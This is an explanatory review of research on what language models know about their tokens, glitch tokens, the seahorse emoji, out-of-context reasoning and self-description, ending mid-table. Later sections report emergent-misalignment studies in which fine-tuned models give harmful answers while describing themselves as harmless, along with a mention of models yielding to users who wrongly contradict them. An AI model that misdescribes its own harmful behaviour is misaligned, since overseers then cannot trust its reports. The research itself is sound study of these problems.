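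In answers where a model claimed that the task was too long for its token limit, the estimates were on average about 24% too high. In the others, they were about 19% too low. All the problems fitted well within the models' limits, but the models often gave up anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.7 abandoned the task and claimed not to have enough room in 73% of its failures, compared with 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

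Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. This is hard to establish because the models gave their estimates only after answering. The wording of the question may also explain some of the 24%. If a model gives up halfway and is then asked how many tokens the solution required, it could reasonably give a higher number than it used, and this would count as an error in the ratio.

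The averages also don't show how accurate the individual estimates were. If half of a model's estimates were double the right number and the rest were 50% too low, the average ratio would still be 1.25. So the results show that the models' estimates were biased, but not that they were usually within a quarter of the right number.

Another test, *TASE* (2025), uses "token awareness" to mean the ability to count the units in a text and to write a text of a given length. Most models became less accurate as the text got longer, with OpenAI's o3 as the exception. But the test seems to measure length largely in words, so it probably doesn't test what models know about their tokenizers.

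A model has some internal information about token counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks by starting from the number of tokens since the last break. We don't know whether models use this kind of information when asked for a count or rely on a rule of thumb, such as four characters per token. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same text split into 50 tokens and into 100, and asking for the count each time. The answer should change only if the model counts the tokens it receives.

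### The same text in different pieces

The tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but researchers can easily bypass it and give the model other tokens from its vocabulary that spell the same string. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, there are three ways to build "new" (n + e + w, ne + w, or new) and three to build "est". Together with the single token for the whole word, that makes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 ways to write "newest", but the tokenizer uses only one.

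Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied how a model called OLMo-2-7B handles such cuts. Its developers have published copies from different stages of its training, so the researchers could follow the change over time. They took prompts from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cut each one in several unusual ways, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. If h₀ is the hidden state for the standard cut and hᵤ the one for an unusual cut u, the displacement is

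xᵤ = hᵤ − h₀.

They then calculated the size of the average displacement and the variance for each layer. The first measures how far unusual cuts shift the hidden state in a common direction, and the second measures how much the displacements differ between cuts. If all unusual cuts produced the same displacement, the average would be large and the variance zero. The hidden state would then show that the cut was unusual but not which cut it was.

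Both quantities fell substantially during training but did not reach zero, so the model came to process different tokenizations of the same text more similarly, although it had trained only on standard ones. In the last layer, however, the average displacement grew.

That exception may partly reflect a change of scale, because in this model the last measurement differs from the one before it only by an operation that rescales the hidden state. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern across the layers, so the model may have become more robust to disturbances in general, not specifically to unusual ways of splitting text into tokens.

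### How much performance survives?

Jain and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences affect the model's answers by having it solve each problem several times, with the text cut into tokens differently each time. The model always chose the most probable next token, so any difference between its answers had to come from the cut. They measured how often at least one of k cuts led to a correct solution.

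This measure rose with k on programming problems and mathematical word problems. The model solved a few programming tasks only with unusual cuts, although such cuts could hurt its results on easy problems. A model can score high on this measure even if the cut matters. If it failed on 60% of cuts and the failures were independent, it would still find a solution within five cuts 92% of the time.

The average failure rate is more informative here. It was higher with unusual cuts than with the standard one throughout training, but the two rates fell together. They dropped early in the original training on text, and more sharply when developers fine-tuned the model on examples of instructions and answers. Training on preferences between answers lowered them further, and the final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference.

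Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning plays a dominant role in making models insensitive to how text is cut into tokens. Another explanation fits their data about equally well. Fine-tuning also makes the model much better at solving programming problems with the standard cut, and a better programmer should do better with any readable prompt. Jain and colleagues note that robustness follows general competence and does not look like a separate skill. Clearer evidence that fine-tuning teaches insensitivity would be a gap between the failure rates for standard and nonstandard cuts that shrinks by more than the general improvement can explain.

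Typos did less damage than unusual cuts, even though only typos change the text. Jain and colleagues suggest that a change in wording helps the model explore other solutions. Familiarity may also matter. The web is full of typos, and the tokenizer cuts misspelled words by its usual rules, but a sequence such as ne + w + es + t never occurs in the training text.

A 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, which the research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* summarizes, found that models perform worse as text is split into smaller tokens. On some tasks, however, an unusual split improved the results without extra training. This may be because standard tokenizers divide long numbers inconsistently, which makes arithmetic harder. The agenda also cites Ghosh and Jyothi, who found that models are less robust to unusual splits in languages whose words usually take several tokens.

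According to the same agenda, Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's early layers combine the pieces of a word into a hidden state close to the embedding the word would have as a single token. Models have to learn this for ordinary text, because names, rare words and program code often consist of several tokens. A model that can put together "icion" and "ary" can use the same skill to read a word split into pieces it has never seen side by side.

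### Can a model tell which cut it received?

If a model treats all ten ways of splitting "newest" into tokens alike, that is a good sign it has learned that they spell the same word. But if it treated them exactly alike, its hidden states would contain no information about which split it had received, so it could not report where the word was split. A model that better understands what its tokens spell may therefore know less about the tokens themselves.

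In ordinary use, a model loses little by discarding this information, because the standard cut adds nothing to what the text already says.

Models do keep some information about how words were split, though. They occasionally split words into unusual tokens when they write, which a reader can't see because the tokens join up into normal text. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* reports preliminary experiments in which each unusual split raised the odds of another in the next word by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2 on average. For Olmo-7B, the factor was 2.6 one or two words later and still 1.35 after thirty to sixty words.

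They also kept the text of a prompt the same and changed only how many of its words had unusual cuts. When half of them did, the models wrote unusual pieces 8 to 17 times as often as with a normal prompt. Since the text was identical, the models' output must have depended on the cut. (An increase of this size can still leave unusual pieces rare, if they were very rare to begin with.)

The most likely explanation is that models continue a text the way it began, including its spelling, its style and how its words are cut into tokens. To do this, a model needs information about the cuts, but it doesn't need to be able to answer questions about them. Similarly, GPT-J's embeddings contained information about letters that the model could not use to answer yes-or-no questions.

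The ability to read unusual cuts does not require knowledge of the merge rules, so it is poor evidence that a model knows them. The agenda argues that models can't have learned the rules properly, because their performance depends on how far a cut is from the standard one. This doesn't quite follow, because a model could encode the rules accurately and still do worse on sequences it wasn't trained on, just as a person who knows the alphabet perfectly reads more slowly when someone puts a space after every letter.

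### Tokens that training left out

Most vocabularies contain a few tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text. Researchers call them *under-trained tokens* or, informally, glitch tokens. They are useful for studying how models learn about tokens because the training text provides almost no evidence about them.

Glitch tokens arise because developers build the tokenizer on one sample of text and train the model on another. Rumbelow and Watkins think this happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The tokenizer's sample seems to have included online shops' internal code, logs from computer games and long Reddit threads, where strings such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" were common enough to become tokens. OpenAI then selected the training text more carefully, and probably left most of those pages out.

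One of the tokens is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. It was the username of someone who posted in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. Another is " davidjl". According to Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”*, it probably comes from davidjl123, the forum's most active user, with 163,477 posts.

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens by accident while sorting embeddings into groups with similar meanings. When they looked up the token closest to the centre of each group, the same odd strings kept appearing. They explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that these tokens are among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

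They had no good explanation for this, but a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* suggests one. Some models have one table of numbers for reading tokens and another for writing them. In those models, if a token never appears in training, nothing teaches the model what its row in the reading table should be. GPT-2 uses the same table for both, so training still adjusts the rows of these tokens, making them less probable because they are never the correct next token. The rows all receive much the same adjustments, so they should end up close together.

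An unusual position in the table is only a hint that a token is under-trained, so Rumbelow and Watkins also tested the tokens directly. They asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed to repeat a few thousand properly. They then gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and narrowed them down to 374. Of these, 241 only confused the model, and the other 133 produced much stranger behaviour.

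Such tokens are also a practical problem because an AI agent can come across one by chance in a web page or document, and the resulting error may be hard to trace.

### What the models did with them

These are some of the answers when people asked chat models to repeat a token:

| Token | Model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | ChatGPT | distribute |
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | 182 |
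| " guiActiveUn" | ChatGPT | reception |
| " Smartstocks" | ChatGPT | Followers; two weeks later, 406 |
| " davidjl" | GPT-4 | jndl, jspb or JDL |

The first four come from Rumbelow and Watkins in early 2023 and the last from Willison that June. OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem in ChatGPT by mid-February, but GPT-4 evidently had trouble with at least one of the same strings. Two of its three answers contain the letters j, d and l, so it may have had some information about the spelling.

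The wrong answers followed a pattern. A post in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, two closely related OpenAI models, reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". Text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often wrote one or the other. Each model seems to have treated the token as if it were a particular ordinary word. Even an embedding that training has hardly changed has a position in the embedding space, and the layers above process it like any other.

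Spelling was just as revealing. On ordinary tokens, most of the mistakes Watkins collected in *The “spelling miracle”* have an obvious connection with the right answer:

| Token | GPT-3's spelling | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| " align" | A-L-I-N-E | sounds the same |
| " diabetes" | D-I-A-B-E-T-I-S | sounds similar |
| " Thrones" | T-H-O-R-N-E-S | same letters, wrong order |
| " activation" | A-C-T-I-O-N | missing its middle |
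| "lucent" | L-U-C-I-D | related word |

Some mistakes came from the prompt. When the worked example in the prompt was "table", GPT-3 spelled " Taliban" as T-A-B-L-A-N-I. It spelled the word correctly when the example was "wings" or "crush".

Watkins also asked GPT-3 to spell 124 glitch tokens, and recorded which letters were probable at each step. For a quarter of them, the most probable first letter was I. GPT-3 got the first letter right for 20% of the 67 tokens that consist only of ordinary letters. By comparison, GPT-J, a smaller model with the same vocabulary, correctly named the first letter of about 97% of ordinary tokens. For many of the tokens made of punctuation or Japanese characters, the probable spellings included A-B-C-D-E-F, which is a reasonable continuation if the token provides no information about its spelling.

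GPT-3 seems to have learned some of the meaning of a few tokens but not their spelling. For " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, one of the most probable spellings began G-R-E-G. For " Dragonbound", from a game about dragons, the model gave some probability to spellings that began "demon" and "dinosaur". These names, or at least their context, must have appeared in its training data often enough for it to learn roughly what they refer to. Learning the letters takes more evidence. But with 124 tokens and many possible spellings for each, a few spellings are likely to look meaningful by chance.

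The comparison with ordinary tokens supports the view that models learn spelling from patterns in the training text, since the ability mostly disappears when that text is missing. But the comparison doesn't test spelling alone. GPT-3 often could not even repeat the tokens that lacked this text, so it may have failed to identify them before trying to spell them.

### Did any of them say they did not know?

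When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat glitch tokens, which it could not process, its replies included "I don't understand", "I can't say that" and "I'm sorry, I didn't hear you". In a sense, these replies showed self-knowledge, because they describe the problem fairly accurately.

But the same request also produced insults, religious phrases and "You are a banana". With identical settings, GPT-3 responded to the token "StreamerBot" sometimes with "You're a jerk" and sometimes with a reply that it didn't know what the user was talking about. If the end of a request is unreadable, many continuations are about equally probable, and "I didn't hear you" is one that people often write after a garbled question. Such a reply could warn an observer that something is wrong with the token, but it does not show that GPT-3 had identified what was wrong.

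ChatGPT answered "distribute" with no warning that it might be wrong, so a user who did not know what the string was supposed to be would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Watkins's software accepted only letters and an end mark, so the spelling tests could not have shown the model admitting ignorance. He also used the software to generate whole sentences, and one for " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins "I cannot play this game now". But he supplied the first letters and chose among the possible continuations at each step. He describes the results as a joint product of GPT-3 and the user, so they are not evidence of what the model could report.

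### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT and other chatbots, when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, answered yes and then produced a fish, a horse or a long series of sea creatures. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. In one recorded answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote that the emoji had existed since 2020, displayed a seal, and gave the code number for the hippopotamus.

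The model is wrong about Unicode, which has no seahorse emoji, and it also fails to notice that it can't write the emoji it has promised. Theia Vogel, who published the best-known analysis, suggests two possible reasons for the mistake about Unicode in a passage quoted by *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025). Models may have learned it from the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may infer that the emoji exists because so many other sea animals have one. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

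To study why models fail to write the seahorse emoji, Vogel used the logit lens, which shows what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarizes the finding that, in the late layers, the hidden state comes to represent something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". To produce a token, the model compares this state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and "picks the closest token – a fish emoji", according to an explanation reprinted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025).

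A small example with invented numbers shows why the model gets no warning. Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the current one is (2, 1, 3). The score of each token is the sum of its own three numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the hidden state. The model then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

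| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 64% |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 24% |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9% |
| The word "fish" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

If there were a seahorse emoji with the numbers (1, 1, 1), it would score 6 and its probability would be 64%, the same as the fish's with a score of 5. The model would be as confident in the fish as it would have been in the seahorse, because the probabilities depend only on how the scores compare with each other. Spicker likewise says that information about the quality of the match exists inside the model but gets lost in the last step.

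He also argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that only its vocabulary is at fault, so more facts would not help. Both claims seem wrong. The model's statement that a seahorse emoji exists is a factual error, and the model can't write the emoji because there isn't one. A missing token is not by itself an obstacle, because many vocabularies include every byte, and a model can combine bytes to write characters that have no token of their own.

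Spicker is more convincing about the difference between knowing that something exists and knowing that one can produce it. Ordinary training on text gives a model little chance to learn what it can produce. After each prediction, training continues with the token that the human author wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. And because no text contains a seahorse emoji, the model never has to predict one and can't find out that it writes a fish instead.

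When the finished model answers a user, it reads its own output as input, so it can recognize that the fish emoji it has just written isn't a seahorse. But it can't tell from this that no seahorse emoji exists, so it often tries again, which explains the strange answers in which ChatGPT corrects itself repeatedly. Training that scores a model's own answers could teach it about such gaps, at least for the characters that come up.

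A model can also learn the answer from other people. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that the emoji does not exist while ChatGPT was still failing, and they also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. They could have found it through a web search or learned it from their training text, but either way, the information about what chatbots can't write came from someone who had watched chatbots try to write it.

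## Do models learn other facts about themselves from indirect evidence?

Researchers have found that models can also learn facts unrelated to tokens from many faint clues, much as they learn spelling. In some experiments, these facts concern the model's own behaviour.

The general name for this is *out-of-context reasoning*. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes some reasoning, none of which appears in the text in front of it. One of his examples asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined, inside its layers, the stored facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year.

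The inductive form is closer to how models learn spelling. The model trains on many separate examples, none of which states the conclusion, and later uses the conclusion without the examples in its context. Evans suggests that part of this reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. A model that gives "uen" and "uis" similar embeddings because both follow "inq" is reasoning only in this loose sense.

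### The unnamed city

In the standard demonstration, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, identifying each city only by a code such as "City 50337". One training example asked for the distance between Santiago and City 50337 and gave the answer as 11,800 kilometres. Others asked for compass directions, such as whether City 50337 is north or south of Kinshasa. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not simply name a near neighbour. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, to keep the model from matching it with a memorised figure.

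The data contain more than enough information to find the city. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, a second distance leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third usually decides between them. The random errors mostly cancel out. An error spread evenly between −200 and +200 km has a standard deviation of 200/√3, or about 115 km. With distances to 500 cities in all directions, the best estimate of the position would typically be off by about

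115 × √(2/500) ≈ 7 km

north to south, and by the same amount east to west.

After training on about 5,000 examples per city, GPT-3.5 was asked which city each code stood for, with none of the examples in its prompt. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use the city's identity to answer another question. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

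Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it reason in writing. It did no better than their baseline. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling individual distances and combining them when asked.

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The distances were precise enough to tell the two apart, since the model could distinguish London from Paris, which are also roughly 350 km apart. GPT-3.5 seems to have expected a famous city so strongly that the evidence did not overcome it. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for the main test, so the 56% comes from favourable conditions.

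Another of their tasks shows how weak the individual clues can be. Each training example reported a single flip of a biased coin, and the model later had to say whether the coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. All the models preferred the answer 80%, even those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models had evidently learned something about their coin's bias, even though they couldn't answer the question reliably.

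GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took. Both are now old, so these results show that the ability existed by 2024 but are little evidence of how far it extends today.

### From cities to habits

Betley and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of consistent choices, such as always preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. None of the examples labelled an option as risky, but when asked afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

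Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. In the third, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a certain word, without using the word itself. They measured how often the models' answers fitted what they had learned to do:

| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Fitting answers |
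|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% |
| Getting people to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting people to say "spring" | The same, with another list | 56% |

These percentages mean little without a comparison, because a model might call its code vulnerable simply because it tends to describe itself unfavorably. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a partial comparison. They extracted the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied it to the questions about code, then applied the change from the code training to the questions about risk. Only 10% to 22% of the answers were then fitting. The self-descriptions therefore depended on what the model had trained on, not on a general tendency to describe itself unfavorably.

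### Behaviour that the model does not describe

Other trained habits barely change how a model describes itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to show a wide range of behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when asked to correct spelling, and then asked them general questions about unusual behaviour. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest.

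The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be added to a finished model, to make many such models describe their behaviour. With the adapter, models whose behaviours were not in its training data described them correctly 37.7% of the time at the smallest size and 77.3% at the largest. As with the SpellingBee probe, some of the skill may come from the adapter, which learned from many solved examples, rather than from the model it was added to.

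Sometimes a model's description is the opposite of its behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, produced six such versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed each version a description of a well-behaved AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more:

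| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models started from the same point and had the same sort of indirect evidence about themselves. When the version trained on insecure code was shown one of its harmful answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own answer as the more likely one only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

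This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' finding that a model described its code as insecure. The examples directly demonstrate the habit of writing insecure code, whereas being a misaligned AI is a much broader conclusion. Still, it shows that a model can acquire a general tendency without learning to describe itself as having it.

### Putting numbers on a preference

A one-word answer such as "risk" can be right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condominiums, which differed in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher total

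U = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each a is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale.

As an invented example, suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of +80, and that the other attributes are equal. An apartment with values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light scores −54 + 40 = −14, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.4 scores −12 + 32 = 20, so he chooses the second although it has less light. The models trained on 50 such choices per character and never saw the weights.

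In a separate conversation, the models had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues compared these reports with the weights they could infer from the models' actual choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
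| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, since the original models could not guess that Macbeth likes low ceilings. But the reports were far from exact. They accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74.

For the last row, the models were trained to report on half of the characters and tested on the other half. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Plunkett and colleagues interpret this as a more general improvement in explaining choices, but part of it could come from learning when to use minus signs. A model that at first interprets "how heavily" as a question about importance will report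 a large positive number for noise, even though it prefers quiet apartments. Learning to make that number negative would raise the correlation without improving the model's knowledge of its preferences.

The model may have learned these preferences as facts about a character rather than about itself. The training examples concern Macbeth, and a person who read his 50 choices could estimate his weights without being Macbeth. The model is in a somewhat different position, because it both makes his choices and reports on them. One test would be to find cases where the model learned the weights imperfectly and check whether its reports match Macbeth's assigned preferences or the preferences shown by its own choices.

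### What changes inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task on open models to study how accurate reports come about. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices only, with no practice in reporting, and saved copies along the way:

| Correlation | Copy 1,000 | Copy 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the assigned weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
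| Reports with the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The early copy made its choices well but could hardly describe them. The ability to describe them developed much later, when the choices had little room left to improve. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report on their choices accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

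The researchers removed the trained adapter from one layer after another to see what had changed. The choices and reports responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the late copy than in the early copy, so the information about preferences had moved towards the beginning of the network. The researchers suggest that a model can describe its preferences only if the information is available before the layers that produce the description.

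In a further experiment that supports this, Atkinson and colleagues limited which layers training could change in Qwen3-14B. The model has 40 layers and could not report its preferences after normal training. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Something similar may explain GPT-J's trouble with yes-or-no questions about letters.

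They also asked whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the model. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of the early and late copies, 32 on each, and estimated how much each part of an adapter mattered for each task. On a scale where 1 means identical, the patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, switching on the parts that mattered most for one task also restored much of the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts for the same effect.

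This is the best evidence so far that a model's description of its choices can depend on the same stored information as the choices themselves. But all the accurate adapters were built on one copy and all the inaccurate ones on another, so the 32 pairs mostly compare two stages of a single training run. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet be used to tell whether an individual model's report is trustworthy. A test on Gemma 4 gave a mixed result. The 31-billion-parameter version reported accurately and also relied on early layers, but without the long delay.

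Written reasoning helped here, as it does with counting letters. In one run, Qwen3-32B gave fairly accurate reports even early in training if it could reason first.

### How this compares with spelling

These experiments have the same basic form as the ones on spelling, but they differ in what the learned fact is about:

| Fact | Indirect evidence | What it concerns | Can the model state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
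| The letters in a token | Neighbouring tokens, grammar, some spelled-out words | English and the vocabulary | Large models usually can |
| The tokenizer's merge rules | Which tokens follow which | The tokenizer | No good evidence that it can |
| City 50337 is Paris | Distances and directions | The world | About half the time (GPT-3.5) |
| A taste for risk | The choices it trained on | The model's behaviour | Often |
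| Macbeth's weights | 50 choices | A character the model plays | Roughly |
| Various implanted habits | Examples of the habit | The model's behaviour | Rarely, without extra training |

Treutlein, Betley and Plunkett each worked with colleagues to build training sets in which nearly every example bears on the hidden fact. Nobody arranged the clues about spelling, which are scattered through ordinary text, and a model learns from them while learning everything else. Spelling is the more impressive case in this respect, but a model gets far more text to learn it from, and some of that text states the answer outright.

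One experiment falls between the two kinds. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wooldridge, Kraus and colleagues, trained only the embeddings of new tokens, on statements such as a < b and b < c, and kept the rest of the model fixed. The models then mostly did better than chance on questions such as whether a < c, though not consistently. So an embedding can store what is learned from indirect evidence in a form the rest of the model can use, as it seems to do with first letters.

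Another model would learn spelling or the hidden city equally well from the same data. Any sufficiently capable model with the same tokenizer could learn that "newest" contains a w, and GPT-4 identified the cities better than GPT-3.5 did.

The question is less simple for a taste for risk. If we fine-tune a second model on the same choices, it also becomes risk-seeking, and its description is then true of itself. For a fair comparison, we have to give the second model the choices as information about the first. It would then easily conclude that the first model likes risk. The first model's only advantage is that it can answer without being shown the choices again.

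Even this advantage is hard to find for behaviour that nobody has deliberately implanted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict how often they would do things such as giving in to a user who wrongly contradicts them. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave a better prediction of a model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.35. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports the opposite result for models trained to predict themselves, so the outcome depends on the task and the training.

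### Self-knowledge or a text pattern?

One explanation of these results is that the model has learned a pattern in text that happens to be about itself, without any introspection. The best evidence for this comes from the internals of the risk-seeking models.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained an adapter on risky or safe choices in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. An adapter can in principle change each hidden state differently. They found that this one pushed nearly all of them along the same line, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They could replace it with a single fixed list of numbers v, so that each affected hidden state h simply became

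h + v.

For a model trained to play safe, the tokens closest to this list included "lowering", "cautious" and "cautions", but also "clarinet". Bozoukov and colleagues found that one such list was also enough for the insecure code and the word game.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had an internal representation of risk before the fine-tuning. Training pushes the hidden states towards that representation because doing so makes the risky options more probable. The same push makes the word "risk" more probable when someone asks the model what it prefers. The model need not have observed its own choices or drawn conclusions from them. Weckauff and colleagues describe a similar possibility for harmful models, which may call themselves misaligned because the character they have learned to play would say so.

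This reading also explains why the descriptions can be false. *Generalization or Hallucination?* argues that models draw both correct and false conclusions from new facts through the same mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not one causes the other. Nothing in such a mechanism checks whether a self-description is true. Weckauff and colleagues found early signs that harmful behaviour and self-description lie along almost unrelated directions in the hidden states, so training could easily change one without changing the other.

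The same objection could be made about spelling. A model that has learned the letters of "newest" from text patterns has not inspected its tokenizer, but it still knows the letters and can use them. If self-knowledge means true and usable information about oneself, however acquired, a risk-seeking model that calls itself risk-seeking has some. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is sceptical, but it criticises the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states beyond their ordinary computation.

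Plunkett and colleagues' results are also hard to explain with the simplest version of the deflationary account. A push towards one concept can make a model call itself risky, but it can't by itself explain 500 random weights spread over 100 characters. The model must have stored something more detailed, and Atkinson and colleagues' work suggests that accurate reports draw on it. But shared storage doesn't prove introspection, because a model that uses one stored fact about City 50337 to name both its country and its food would presumably show some overlap too.

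What matters for relying on such descriptions is whether they change when the behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They made the models harmful by fine-tuning them on wrong answers to trivia questions, and then trained them on the right answers. These are the averages on scales from 0 to 1:

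| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Harmfulness according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, and the two correlated at 0.79 across all 15 models in the study, including some trained on code. But the second round of training undid about 83% of the rise in the self-ratings and only 44% of the rise in harmful answers, so the retrained models described themselves as nearly harmless while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

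## Can a model tell which letter questions it will get wrong?

A model's confidence on letter questions is easier to check than its description of its own habits, because each question has one right answer. We can ask the model how sure it is about each word and compare that with whether it answered correctly. To check a description of habits, someone has to decide what counts as risky or harmful.

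### Measuring confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. *Overconfidence* is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. The *Brier score* measures how far off the individual estimates are. If p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of

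(p − y)².

Lower is better, and a model that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a model has to count a letter that occurs once, twice or three times, all equally often, and can only guess. It is right a third of the time. If it says 95% every time, its Brier score is

⅓ × (0.95 − 1)² + ⅔ × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.60.

If it says 33% every time, the score is

⅓ × (0.33 − 1)² + ⅔ × (0.33 − 0)² ≈ 0.22.

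The model that says 33% is calibrated, but it still can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so its confidence gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check. Another model might also be right a third of the time but recognize that half of the words are hopeless for it. It says 0% for those and 67% for the others, of which it gets two-thirds right:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
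|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every word | 33% | 62 points | 0.60 | 0.50 |
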